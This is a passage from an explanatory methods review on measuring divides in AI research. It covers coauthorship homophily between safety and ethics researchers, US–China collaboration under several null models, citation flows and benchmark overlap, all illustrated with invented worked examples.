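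- **Use information from outside the papers.** *Collaboration in sensor network research* (2009) measured assortativity by authors' university, department, position and country of origin. Departments could work for safety and ethics too, though plenty of computer scientists study ethics.

If homophily stayed near 80% under all three methods, the case for a real divide would be much stronger. Roytburg and Miller have published their code and filtered data, so other researchers could try the first two methods without collecting new papers.

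### How much depends on a few bridge authors

Roytburg and Miller argue that exchange between the two communities depends on a handful of people. The 1% of authors with the most links were on 58.0% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers, and the top 5% were on 88.1%. (The abstract attributes the 5% finding to papers, but the results are for authors.)

| Share of cross-group routes through top authors | Observed | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
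|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1%, nobody removed | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5%, nobody removed | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5%, 100 authors removed | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| Top 5%, 200 authors removed | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

With shuffled labels, the top 1% of authors were still on 52.9% of routes, so most of the concentration would appear between any two groups chosen at random from this network. Only about five percentage points are related to the division between safety and ethics. These authors are like D in the small example in that they connect almost everyone, including safety researchers to one another.

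Roytburg and Miller then removed the authors with the most links to see how the network would change. After they removed 100 people, the share of routes through the top 1% fell from 58.0% to zero. They interpret this as extreme fragility and write that connectivity fell far faster than in the null models.

The paper's figures do not support this. The share also fell to zero in both null models, probably because the top 1% of 4,564 people is only about 46, all of whom would have been among the 100 removed. For the top 5%, the share fell more slowly in the real network than in either null model. In any case, bridge concentration measures who is on the remaining routes, so a direct test of fragility would instead count the safety–ethics pairs left without a route.

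The effect on homophily is better evidence. Removing 100 authors raised homophily from 83.1% to 85.8%, removing 200 raised it to 89.7%, and removing 400 raised it to 90.7%. Cross-group links therefore fell from 16.9% of the total to 9.3% when about one author in eleven was removed. The best-connected people seem to supply more than their share of links between the communities. Some of the effect may come from the labels, since someone with many papers has had more chances to publish on both sides.

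Tracking bridge authors could give early warning of fragmentation. Each year, an analyst could count the people who had recently published with both groups and check how many still did. That number might fall before homophily rises, though nobody has tested this on safety research. Simulations that remove authors from the network also exaggerate the damage, because they leave out anyone who would take those authors' place. When a bridge author retires, former students may keep working with both groups.

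### From one measurement to a trend

Roytburg and Miller combined all six years into a single network, so their study can show separation but not whether it is growing. Combining years also creates routes that never existed at any one time. If researchers A and B wrote a paper together in 2020, and B and C wrote one in 2025, the network contains a route from A to C even if A left research in 2021.

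The number of papers rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, so the results mostly describe recent years. An analyst could divide the data into three two-year periods with 1,177, 2,119 and 3,146 papers. The 2025 data lack NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences, because their proceedings were not yet in the databases used. A fair comparison would also exclude both conferences from the earlier years.

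Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) built a proper time series from 127,065 preprints on AI in general, dated 2021 to 2025. For each month, they calculated the share of papers with both university and company authors and divided it by the share expected if authors had formed teams at random.

This calculation accounts for team size, because larger teams are more likely to include both university and company authors by chance. If 80% of authors worked at universities and the rest at companies, 32% of random pairs would include both, but 67% of random teams of five would. The average team in the data grew from 4.4 to 5.5 people. Without the correction, this growth could have been mistaken for closer ties between universities and companies.

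The monthly index was mostly between 0.23 and 0.37, with no sustained trend. A low and steady index is a sign of separation without fragmentation, although Maganur and Kejriwal write of a "deepening institutional divide". In one subfield, human–computer interaction, the two sectors moved slightly closer together.

Such a series could easily cause a false alarm. In December 2025 the index dropped to 0.006 because data collection for that month was incomplete and had found only 12 joint papers. Maganur and Kejriwal rightly excluded that month. They also estimated affiliations for papers that lacked them, and this alone raised the index by 0.08 to 0.15. That increase is about as large as the whole range of normal monthly values, so a change in how well a database records affiliations could look like a change in collaboration.

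### A network of 200 well-known papers

A smaller study had more encouraging results. Thieser, a PhD student in social science, and a colleague posted it on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. They hand-picked 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025, written by 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. They started from landmark papers, then followed online discussions, searched for work by prominent researchers and checked four expert reading lists.

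Each link had a weight of 1 ÷ √(n − 1), where n is the paper's number of authors, to stop papers with many authors from dominating. Each link from a ten-author paper therefore counts a third as much as a link from a two-author paper.

Over 95% of the authors belonged to a single *component*, a set of people who can all reach one another through a chain of coauthors. Fewer than 10% of authors had several affiliations across their papers, but they made up over 60% of the quarter of authors who were most often on the shortest chains between others. Many had moved between universities and companies mid-career.

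Assortativity among institutions was only 0.087, which Thieser and her colleague read as a sign that work across institutions holds the field together. They don't define the figure precisely, but their discussion implies that it measures how types of institution, such as universities and companies, mix. Assortativity can also mean the tendency of well-connected members of a network to link to one another. *Mixing patterns and community structure in networks* reports that this kind is usually positive in social networks. If they measured that tendency, the 0.087 would not measure how universities and companies mix.

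Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers, but elite universities were more central. The centrality measure gives an institution a high score if its partners have high scores. The companies' lower scores suggest that they mostly publish with their own staff, though they may also do joint work they keep secret.

Readers of the post questioned the choice of papers. One pointed out that fellowship programmes, which pair new researchers with experienced mentors, had contributed to hundreds of safety papers, including about 185 from one programme, MATS. The reader expected that adding these papers would bring the total to 400 or 500. Fellows may also list their university as their affiliation, which would make universities look more central than they are.

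Another reader, who posts as josh l, objected that the 200 papers represent what a few forums and experts regard as the canon. A third recommended repeating the analysis on a much larger and less selective set. Thieser agreed that this would be an important check but worried that choosing papers by keyword would distort the results because the field's vocabulary is so varied.

The selection method may also explain part of the main result. Searching for more papers by the same prominent researchers tends to add papers that share an author with the set. The set also has about nine distinct authors per paper, compared with about three in Roytburg and Miller's corpus, and long author lists connect many people at once. A single large component is therefore weak evidence that the field is united.

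### Why both studies can be right

A network can be connected and still be separated into groups. All eight people in the small example belong to one component, yet homophily is 80%. Thieser and her colleague found that chains of coauthors connect almost everyone in their network, while Roytburg and Miller found that few links cross between safety and ethics.

The studies also measured different divisions. Thieser's network shows links between institutions within AI safety research and contains little ethics research. Company and university researchers could work together closely on safety while both ignored ethics researchers. In a network of institutions, a university with a safety laboratory and an ethics centre is also a single point, even if their staff have never met.

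An average can also hide a lot of variation. *Multiscale mixing patterns in networks* (2017) presents five invented networks, each with 40 members, 160 links and an overall assortativity of exactly zero, but very different mixing patterns around individual members. An assortativity of 0.087 could likewise come from a network in which most universities work with everyone and a few companies keep to themselves.

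Researchers could find out how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of papers by applying each study's method to the other's papers. They would calculate assortativity between types of institution in Roytburg and Miller's 6,442 papers. They would also calculate homophily between safety and ethics in a larger version of Thieser's collection, using labels that don't depend on the joint papers.

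## Measuring decoupling between the United States and China

A coauthorship network can link countries as well as people. Each paper that researchers in Beijing and Boston write together adds one to the weight of the link between China and the United States. Several groups have used such links to look for decoupling. Some report that collaboration is thriving and others that it is breaking down, mainly because they measured it in different ways.

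Nearly all of these studies cover AI research as a whole, and some cover dozens of other technologies. ETO estimates that safety papers make up about 2% of AI research, so joint safety work could collapse without visibly changing the total for joint AI research.

### Three ways to count the same papers

Raw counts show a close and growing partnership. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, counted 9,660 joint US–China AI papers in 2021, about five times as many as in 2010. The United States and Britain, the next most active pair, had 3,560. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) reported a US–China total of more than 46,000 over a decade. After Japanese government analysts found that joint US–China papers in all fields had fallen 5% in 2021, ETO checked AI papers separately and found a rise of about 3%.

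These counts can't rule out decoupling, because the number of joint papers tends to rise as a field grows. Ellis (2025) reported in *New report shows China dominates in AI research* that China was the strongest AI collaborator of the United States, the UK and the European Union. But China publishes more AI research than anyone else, so it would probably be everyone's largest partner even if its researchers had no special wish to work with foreign colleagues.

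Dividing joint papers by all papers removes the growth of the field. A better comparison also allows for the size of each country:

expected joint papers = US papers × Chinese papers ÷ all papers

This is how many joint papers there would be if having a US author made a paper neither more nor less likely to have a Chinese one. In an invented example, the three measures give three different answers:

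| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Papers with US authors | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Papers with Chinese authors | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Joint papers | 200 | 400 |
| Joint share of all papers | 2% | 2% |
| Expected joint papers | 400 | 1,500 |
| Observed ÷ expected | 0.50 | 0.27 |

The count doubled, the share stayed the same, and the ratio almost halved. Pairs of large countries tend to have a ratio below 1 because most of their papers have no foreign author. A single value therefore means little, but an analyst can track the ratio over time and compare it with the ratio for other pairs.

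### Joint papers at NeurIPS

For the WIRED article *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI Than You Think*, Will Knight counted NeurIPS papers with authors at both US and Chinese institutions.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 4,497 | 5,290 |
| Joint papers | 134 | 141 |
| Joint share | 2.98% | 2.67% |

The count rose by seven while the share fell by about a third of a percentage point. At the 2024 share, the 2025 conference would have had 158 joint papers. To see whether the fall is larger than chance would explain, divide it by its standard error:

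z = (0.0298 − 0.0267) ÷ √[0.0281 × 0.9719 × (1/4,497 + 1/5,290)] ≈ 0.9

Here 0.0281 is the joint share for both years combined, and 0.9719 is the remaining share. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 35% of the time, so the gap is not good evidence that anything changed.

These counts don't rule out a change. The number of joint papers would have had to fall to about 123, more than a fifth below the 158, for the difference to pass the usual threshold of z = 2. Comparing two consecutive years of one conference can therefore detect a sudden, large drop but not a slow decline.

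Knight used Codex, OpenAI's coding model, to write the script that searched for US and Chinese institutions, and checked as many results as possible by hand. A handful of misread affiliations could still reverse a change of seven papers. WIRED doesn't give the number of papers from each country, so readers can't calculate an expected count of joint papers from its figures. If Chinese institutions produced a larger share of the 2025 conference's papers, even a constant share of joint papers could mean growing separation.

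### How Gallo and colleagues estimated what chance would produce

The most careful study of expected collaboration is *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026). It proceeds in five steps:

1. Gallo and colleagues took 1,992,760 AI papers from OpenAlex, dated 1990 to 2021, and about 1.24 million other papers, dated up to 2023, that cite them. They dropped papers with no known country.
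2. For each year they built a collaboration network, which links countries by their number of joint papers, and a citation network, which links them by how often they cite each other.
3. They generated 500 random versions of each year's networks and averaged them to get an expected value for every pair of countries.
4. They calculated how far the real value lay from the expected one, in standard deviations. This is the z-score.
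5. They followed each pair's two z-scores, one for joint papers and one for citations, from 2000 to 2021, and sorted the paths into types.

The random networks come from a *maximum-entropy* model. Entropy measures how evenly probability spreads over all possible networks:

S = −Σ P(W) ln P(W)

where P(W) is the probability of network W. Gallo and colleagues chose the probabilities that make S as large as possible, on condition that each country keeps, on average, its real number of partner countries and its real number of joint papers. The model therefore preserves how active each country is internationally and leaves its choice of partners to chance.

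In 2021, Italy had 198 joint papers with France, and Tunisia had 52. Those papers were about 5% of Italy's international papers but almost 15% of Tunisia's. France was a far more important partner to Tunisia than the raw counts suggest.

Researchers in the United States and China have written more AI papers together than those in any other pair of countries since 2008, and the number has kept rising. But the expected number of joint papers was larger and rose faster. Both z-scores fell between 2000 and 2021, so by this measure the two countries were decoupling even as their joint output grew.

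To compare pairs, Gallo and colleagues smoothed each path over five-year windows, stretched or shrank it to a common scale, and had an algorithm group paths of similar shape. Four types emerged:

- **Scientific convergence:** both collaboration and citation rise relative to chance.
- **Scientific divergence:** both fall.
- **Knowledge integration:** citation rises while collaboration falls.
- **Knowledge divergence:** citation falls while collaboration stays about the same.

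The US–China path is classified as scientific divergence. This type indicates the direction of change but not its size, because the paths share a common scale and a slight drift can therefore be grouped with a dramatic change.

Two of the study's findings make political rivalry a less likely explanation for the divergence between the United States and China. The divergence began around 2000, long before the US government treated AI collaboration as a security problem. The most productive AI countries are also mostly diverging from one another. Within the European Union (with Britain included), the largest producers are all diverging from each other while growing closer to smaller members, and security policy is unlikely to explain the divergence between France and Germany. Large research systems may spread their collaborations over more partners as more countries take up AI. Size can't be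 the whole explanation, because Britain and Germany both grew closer to the United States.

The papers also stop in 2021, before ChatGPT and most of the current dispute over AI. OpenAlex has changed its subject labels, so the analysis is worth repeating with the new ones.

### Why a z-score needs a ratio beside it

The z-score is the shortfall in joint papers divided by the standard deviation of the null model. Two null models can predict the same number of joint papers but give very different z-scores if one has a much larger standard deviation.

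The model that Gallo and colleagues use allows a great deal. In their formula, the number of joint papers between two linked countries follows a geometric distribution, like the number of times one has to roll a die before getting a six. When the average of such a distribution is large, its standard deviation is almost equal to the average. For a pair with many expected papers, then,

z ≈ (observed − expected) ÷ expected = (observed ÷ expected) − 1

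This z-score can't fall below about −1, even if two countries stop working together. It can exceed 2, the threshold that Gallo and colleagues set for a significant tie, only if the pair writes at least three times as many joint papers as expected. They report that the US–China tie is not significant, but a pair this large would fall below the threshold even with twice the expected number of papers.

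A second model instead sets the standard deviation to the square root of the expected number, as it is for independent random events. The table compares the two models for a pair that always writes 60% of the expected number of papers.

| Expected papers | Observed papers | Observed ÷ expected | z, wide variation | z, narrow variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −12.6 |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −40 |

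The relationship is the same in both rows. With narrow variation, growth in the field alone more than triples the size of the z-score, so an analyst who plotted the score year by year would report fragmentation that had not happened.

This problem could affect the two checks that Gallo and colleagues ran. One used regression to remove the variation that comes from countries' changing totals. The other rewired the real network, which keeps every country's total exactly fixed. Both methods narrow the variation, and both again showed the United States and China diverging, but some of that trend could come from growth. The main model is less open to this problem because its z-score roughly tracks the ratio, so its falling z-score is better evidence that the ratio fell.

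Gallo and colleagues plot the observed and expected numbers in a supplement. Dividing the observed number by the expected number for each year would show readers how large the shortfall is without requiring them to work it out from a formula.

### When did collaboration peak?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Science and Public Policy*, examined 1.4 million AI publications from Web of Science and divided 25 years into four phases: a Western-led network (2000–2009), China's rise (2010–2016), peak collaboration amid political strain (2017–2021), and "strategic bifurcation" (2022–2025).

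A peak after 2017 is consistent with a divergence that began in 2000 if Zhang and colleagues mean the volume of joint work and Gallo and colleagues mean its level relative to chance. The bifurcation phase is the more interesting claim because it covers years missing from Gallo and colleagues' data. But it includes 2025, for which the databases were probably still incomplete when the study was done.

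The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a defence and security think tank, gives a more exact date. In *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, it reports that joint work peaked in 2019. Its data cover more than 7 million papers on 74 technologies, of which AI is only a part. ASPI gives a joint paper less weight if authors from other countries also took part, and then calculates

collaboration intensity = weighted joint papers ÷ √(US papers × Chinese papers)

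On this measure, US–China collaboration is moving back towards its 2005 level, which may understate the separation. If researchers chose partners at random, intensity would equal the square root of the product of the US and Chinese shares of all papers. ASPI puts China's share at 13% in 2005 and nearly 40% now, so this expected intensity has risen unless the US share fell by more than two-thirds. If it has risen, a return to the 2005 level would leave actual intensity further below the expected level than it was in 2005.

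ASPI attributes the fall to security policies such as the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme against economic espionage. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but also with a fall caused by the pandemic, which began months after the peak.

*Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) uses a statistical model of all the sciences and finds that the tendency of American and Chinese researchers to work together is close to zero or negative, and has weakened further since 2015. Studies that allow for the countries' sizes thus agree that the tendency to collaborate has declined, but their dates for the start of the decline differ by almost two decades, depending on the field and the measure. A forecast of "decoupling" that doesn't specify the field and the measure could therefore be judged right or wrong on the same papers.

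### Could China's domestic growth explain the fall?

The share of joint papers can fall even if nobody has ended a partnership abroad. For example, if Chinese researchers publish far more with one another, joint papers become a smaller part of the total.

Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, makes this case with data from Scopus. China's international share fell between 2018 and 2022 in all 20 fields that Wagner could analyse. The underlying counts for all fields together show how:

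| | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All Chinese publications | 604,000 | 1,310,000 |
| Domestic only | 464,000 | 1,080,000 |
| International | 140,000 | 230,000 |
| International share | 23% | 18% |

*The international counts follow from subtracting Wagner's other two figures.*

International papers rose by about 64%, but domestic ones rose by 133%. (Wagner gives the growth in all publications as 54%, though the counts imply 117%.)

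The pattern across fields is also evidence against deterrence as a simple explanation. American security rules bear most heavily on fields with military uses, such as computer science and engineering, so those fields should have seen the steepest falls if the rules had scared researchers off. Engineering instead had the smallest fall, at 2.7 percentage points, while neuroscience fell 11.5 points and psychology 17.3. The comparison is rough because a field that starts with a high international share has further to fall.

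The larger difficulty is that Wagner counts all of China's foreign partners together. Suppose that Chinese researchers replaced American coauthors with Saudi or Pakistani ones. The international share would not register the switch. The invented figures below show two futures that look identical on Wagner's measure:

| | Start | Domestic growth only | Decoupling as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese papers | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
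| With any foreign coauthor | 300 | 400 | 400 |
| With a US coauthor | 150 | 200 | 100 |
| International share | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| US part of international papers | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The last row distinguishes decoupling from growth in China's domestic research. Such growth lowers every foreign partner's share of Chinese papers by the same proportion, so it doesn't change the US share of China's internationally coauthored papers.

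ASPI reports that American scientists took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016, but only slightly more than a quarter by the time it wrote. Growth in domestic research can't explain this decline, at least across the 74 technologies ASPI covers. But other countries' research also grew, and some of the decline may reflect a wider choice of partners.

To allow for this, an analyst needs to estimate how many joint papers to expect given how much each country collaborates with all others. Gallo and colleagues' null model does this using only international papers, so the boom in China's domestic papers doesn't affect the result, and an increase in China's work with other countries raises the expected number of papers with the United States. Domestic growth is therefore a poor explanation for the divergence they found in AI up to 2021. The question is open for 2022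 onwards, and the most direct way to settle it would be to run the same model on newer papers.

### Countries that work with both sides

If researchers in the United States and China collaborate less, researchers elsewhere may still connect them. A *bridge country* is one whose researchers collaborate closely with both. Zhang and colleagues recommend that governments support such countries. In principle, a loss of bridge countries could be a warning sign, just as a loss of bridge authors could.

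Gallo and colleagues sorted the 30 most productive AI countries by whether they moved closer to or further from the United States and China between 2000 and 2021. Britain and Germany grew closer to the United States and further from China. India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan grew closer to China and further from the United States. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel grew closer to both.

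Which countries appear to have grown closer to both the United States and China depends on the null model. The variance correction adds Australia to the group of six. With the rewired networks, no country grew closer to both; Canada, Italy and Japan grew closer to neither, and France, Israel and the Netherlands to only one.

Gallo and colleagues have a good technical reason to trust their main model more than their rewiring procedure. The procedure accepts each swap with a probability of 1 divided by the product of the two links' weights, which is one in a million for two links of 1,000 papers each. The heaviest links, which matter most here, may therefore hardly get shuffled. Even so, a list of bridge countries that shrinks from six to none under a reasonable alternative is too unstable to serve as a warning signal.

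Singapore hosts much of the diplomacy on AI safety, but in this analysis it was moving towards China and away from the United States. ETO's *Singapore's no exception* also describes a rapid rise in Singapore's joint AI papers with China. A country can host talks between two sides without its researchers becoming equally close to both.

Another way to look for bridges is to measure *betweenness*, the share of shortest routes between other countries that pass through a given one. *Network Evolution and National Interests* (Wagner and Cai, 2026) tracks it across world science. The United States is no longer the indispensable go-between, mainly because other countries now have so many direct links to one another. But when Wagner and Cai give more weight to links with more papers, the United States remains dominant, with a score of about 0.91 in 2024.

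None of these methods shows whether a bridge country brings American and Chinese researchers together. One laboratory at a French university may work with Stanford and another with Tsinghua, and the American and Chinese researchers may never meet. A more direct test would count papers with authors from all three countries, or French researchers who have recently published with both American and Chinese coauthors.

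### Joint papers on AI safety

At least one published count covers AI safety itself. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses ETO's data to chart the percentage of American safety papers with coauthors in each of several other countries. China overtook Britain as the largest foreign partner in 2017 and has kept that position, although most American safety papers have no foreign coauthor. Bucknall and colleagues left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete.

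The chart shows that joint safety research exists and that China leads in it. It can't show whether the two countries are decoupling, because it doesn't account for the growth of Chinese safety research. ETO found that safety research grew by 365% in China and 66% in the United States from 2019 to 2024. If the worldwide total quadrupled over that period, which is about the rate ETO found for 2018 to 2023, joint papers would have had to nearly double to keep the ratio of observed to expected joint papers constant (1.66 × 4.65 ÷ 4 = 1.9). A 50% rise in joint papers would therefore be a decline relative to the expected number.

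In research on bias in AI, part of which falls under ETO's definition of safety, *Whose fairness?* (2026) found 60 papers with Chinese authors and 60 with German authors. Thirteen of the Chinese papers and 14 of the German ones had American coauthors. British researchers worked with Americans more often, on 29 of 79 papers. These numbers are small and come from a single snapshot, so they are evidence about separation, not decoupling. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that political rivalry dominates the choice of coauthors in this subject.

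Anyone can now make a better count. ETO's *Cross-Border Tech Research Metrics* is a free dataset of joint papers for each pair of countries and each year, with AI safety as one of its fields. An analyst could use it to compare the US–China link with links to two other countries, for example Britain and Germany:

R = (US–China papers × UK–Germany papers) ÷ (US–UK papers × China–Germany papers)

Each country appears once in the numerator of R and once in the denominator. If Chinese researchers became more productive, or less inclined to collaborate abroad in general, both of China's counts would change by the same proportion and R would stay the same. R falls when the US–China link weakens compared with what the other links imply. R therefore separates decoupling from domestic growth, and it requires only counts of joint papers.

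Here is an invented case:

| Joint safety papers | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| US–China | 300 | 400 |
| UK–Germany | 60 | 90 |
| US–UK | 200 | 300 |
| China–Germany | 50 | 100 |
| R | 1.8 | 1.2 |

US–China papers rose by a third and R fell by a third, but with counts this small, the fall in R is only about 1.5 standard errors from zero, so chance could explain it. Pooling two or three years and repeating the calculation with other partner countries would give a firmer answer. Using other partner countries would also help avoid mistaking a change in the comparison links for decoupling, since R would fall just as far if British and German researchers stopped working together.

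ETO's dataset omits any pair of countries with fewer than 25 joint papers in a year, because errors in matching authors to countries could outweigh such small counts. This excludes many smaller partners. A paper with American, British and Chinese authors counts once for each of the three pairs, so adding up a country's pairs overstates its number of international papers. The data also miss many Chinese-language publications. ETO marks recent years as incomplete, and an analyst should leave them out.

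For more detailed work, an analyst could use CSET's safety labels for OpenAlex papers, which start in 2010, to run the full null model of Gallo and colleagues on safety papers alone. The analyst would first need to decide whether to count Hong Kong as part of China. Gallo and colleagues treat it as separate, as does *Whose fairness?*, so a paper by authors in Hong Kong and California doesn't count as US–China collaboration in either study. In a field with a few hundred joint papers a year, this choice could change the result more than a year of political developments would.

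## Reading citations and shared benchmarks

Researchers who never write a paper together may still read each other's work and use the same benchmarks. Reference lists record some of this contact, and published benchmark results record more. Counts of citations and shared benchmarks, like counts of joint papers, depend on the sizes of the communities, so an analyst needs an expected count for each, based on those sizes.

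### Who cites whom

To measure citation flow, an analyst takes the papers that two communities published in one year and counts where their references go. These are invented counts for 2026:

| | References to A's papers | References to B's papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A's papers | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| From B's papers | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Total | 11,000 | 4,000 | 15,000 |

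The usual way to find an expected count is to multiply the row total by the column total and divide by the grand total:

expected references from A to B = 10,000 × 4,000 ÷ 15,000 ≈ 2,667

The observed 1,000 is 0.38 of that. From B to A, the expected count is 3,667 and the ratio is 0.55.

These ratios can't show which community ignores the other. In any two-by-two table, the shortfall in cross-citations is the same in both directions (here 1,667 references), so the ratios differ only because the totals differ. The formula also uses the 4,000 references to B to measure B's size, although B would receive more references if A cited it more.

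Counting papers avoids both problems. Suppose A has 6,000 earlier papers that anyone could cite and B has 4,000. Researchers with no preference would direct 60% of their references to A and 40% to B. A cites B 1,000 times, a quarter of the expected 4,000, while B cites A 2,000 times, two-thirds of the expected 3,000. If the papers are equally useful, A neglects B more than B neglects A.

The age of the papers matters too, because new papers have had little time to find readers. The next table splits A's references by the date of the cited paper:

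| | Up to 2022 | 2023–2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's papers | 4,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| B's papers | 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| B's share of papers | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| All references from A | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected references to B | 1,600 | 1,200 | 2,800 |
| Observed references to B | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Observed ÷ expected | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

Most of B's papers are new and A mostly cites older work, so A would cite B less than B's size suggests even if A were neutral. Adjusting for this raises the ratio from 0.25 to 0.36.

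The 0.17 for recent papers could be normal, because papers may always take longer to reach another community. Comparing it with the ratio for papers of the same age in earlier years would test this. If A cited B's recent papers at 0.40 of the expected rate in 2023, A has stopped keeping up, but if the ratio was already 0.17 then, nothing has changed. Dropping references between papers that share an author also helps, because otherwise a fall in joint papers would automatically lower the citation measure.

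Maps of citation flow sometimes omit these corrections. In *Fragmentation of AI research*, Draux mapped citations among 172 fields from 2014 to 2023 and treated a link as weak if it carried less than 10% of a field's citations. Draux therefore judged computational chemistry far removed from AI and machine learning. But a field with 1% of the world's papers could receive 9% of another field's citations, nine times its expected share, and still fall below the threshold. Pooling ten years of citations also hides any change during that period.

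### Why citations outlast collaboration

Researchers keep what they learned from a partner after the partnership ends. A Beijing laboratory that builds on an American method from 2021 can still cite that paper in 2031 without having read anything newer from the United States. A split therefore shows up slowly in total citations and should show up sooner in citations to recent papers.

Some papers cite benchmarks to criticize them. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks, largely to document their failings. In a simple citation count, this review would count the same as a paper that had adopted the benchmarks.

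Researchers make other references out of habit. WIRED found that 292 papers with Chinese authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference featured the transformer, an AI model design from Google. Since the whole field uses transformers, this is weak evidence that Chinese researchers follow Google's current work.

An analyst can tell these cases apart by reading the sentences around a random sample of references and marking each as use, criticism or passing mention. If 30% of 200 references were marked as use, the margin of error would be about six percentage points. References to a method or dataset that the citing researchers used are the best evidence that ideas still pass between the groups.

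### Measuring benchmark overlap

*Benchmark overlap* is the share of tests that two communities both use. The simplest measure is the Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = tests that both use ÷ tests that either uses

It gives a test that one paper tried once the same weight as a test that everyone runs. A weighted version starts from each test's share of a community's total test use:

weighted overlap = sum of the smaller shares ÷ sum of the larger shares

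Both measures run from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The tests in this example are real and appear in *A Living Catalogue of Open Datasets for LLM Safety* (Röttger, 2025), but the percentages are invented.

| Test | Subject | US, year 1 | China, year 1 | US, year 2 | China, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Repeating common falsehoods | 40% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 40% | 30% | 40% | 10% |
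| XSTest | Refusing harmless requests | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| WMDP | Knowledge useful for weapons | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| SafetyBench | Safety knowledge, in Chinese and English | 0% | 10% | 0% | 30% |
| CHiSafetyBench | Recognising and refusing risks, in Chinese | 0% | 10% | 0% | 25% |
| Flames | Values, in Chinese | 0% | 10% | 0% | 25% |

The two communities share two of seven tests in both years, so the Jaccard index stays at 0.29. Weighted overlap falls from 0.54 (70 ÷ 130) to 0.11 (20 ÷ 180), because the Chinese researchers have moved most of their testing to Chinese benchmarks.

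Even two sets of papers from the same community would not score 1, since each paper uses only a few tests. An analyst can find a realistic maximum by repeatedly splitting the American papers into random halves and measuring the overlap between them. If that overlap averages 0.60, an overlap of 0.54 between the two countries is unremarkable.

### Finding out who uses which test

The evaluation sections of papers are the most detailed source, because they name both the tests and the people who ran them. Extracting the names takes care because some tests have ordinary words as names, such as ETHICS, SAFE and CALM, and a keyword search for these would also return papers that never ran them. Other names are shared. "SafetyPrompts" is both a Chinese safety dataset and the name of Röttger's catalogue.

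The reports that companies publish with new models cover developers who write few papers, but the companies choose what to include. Download counts also capture unpublished use, but they rarely show who downloaded a file or why. The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026) reported more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models, but that total doesn't show how many were for research in the United States.

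Until 2025, the obvious starting point was Papers with Code, a free site that linked machine learning papers to the datasets they used. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) took 4,384 datasets and 60,647 papers from it. *CoCon* (2023) combined the site's records with a collection of papers to trace the use of datasets, methods and models.

Papers With Code was closed by its owner, Meta, in July 2025. CodeSOTA's *Papers With Code alternative* (2026), from a competing site, reports that the old address now leads to a list of trending papers on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. A frozen copy of the data survives and is still useful for history, but it can't show a split that began after the closure. It also contains errors. Koch and colleagues found that the site could link a paper to a dataset just because the dataset's name appeared several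 times in the text, so they dropped links where the paper and the dataset shared no research task.

### How few tests developers share

Koch and colleagues used the Gini coefficient to measure how evenly researchers spread their work over datasets between 2015 and 2020. The coefficient is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median for a research task, such as recognising faces, was 0.60. After allowing for the size and age of each task, they estimated a rise of 0.113 over the period. Datasets from just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of 43,140 recorded uses.

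Benchmark overlap is fragile when research communities rely heavily on a few datasets. If two communities share mainly one test and new models reach near-perfect scores on it, each community may pick a different replacement. Their overlap would then collapse even though neither had lost interest in the other's work.

Koch and colleagues also found that researchers often borrowed datasets made for other tasks. In the median task, borrowed datasets accounted for 57.8% of dataset use. In language processing, the area closest to today's chatbots, the median was only 27.4%.

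Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyPrompts*, looked at safety in particular. They found 144 open datasets from June 2018 to December 2024, of which 113 were only in English and 10 only in Chinese. They also read the documents that accompanied 29 leading models as of July 2024:

- Developers reported some safety results for 16 models and none for the other 13.
- For 13 models they reported results on at least one open safety dataset.
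- For 11 models they used private test data that outsiders could not see.
- Across all 29 models they used only 14 open safety datasets, six of them just once.

The most popular dataset was TruthfulQA, with results for eight of the 29 models. The chance that two models picked at random both had TruthfulQA results is about 7%. Low overlap is therefore normal among developers, and finding it between American and Chinese companies would prove little without comparing it with the overlap within each country.

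This problem has continued beyond the 2024 models. According to Blockport's *US-China AI Gap Narrows; Safety Benchmarks Lag* (2026), Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that developers of most frontier models still do not report standardised measures of safety, fairness or factuality.

In the same documents, the second most popular dataset was BBQ, which tests for social bias and was used for six models. This is somewhat encouraging, since companies may be running tests from both safety and ethics research even though researchers in the two communities seldom coauthor papers.

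### When the same test serves different aims

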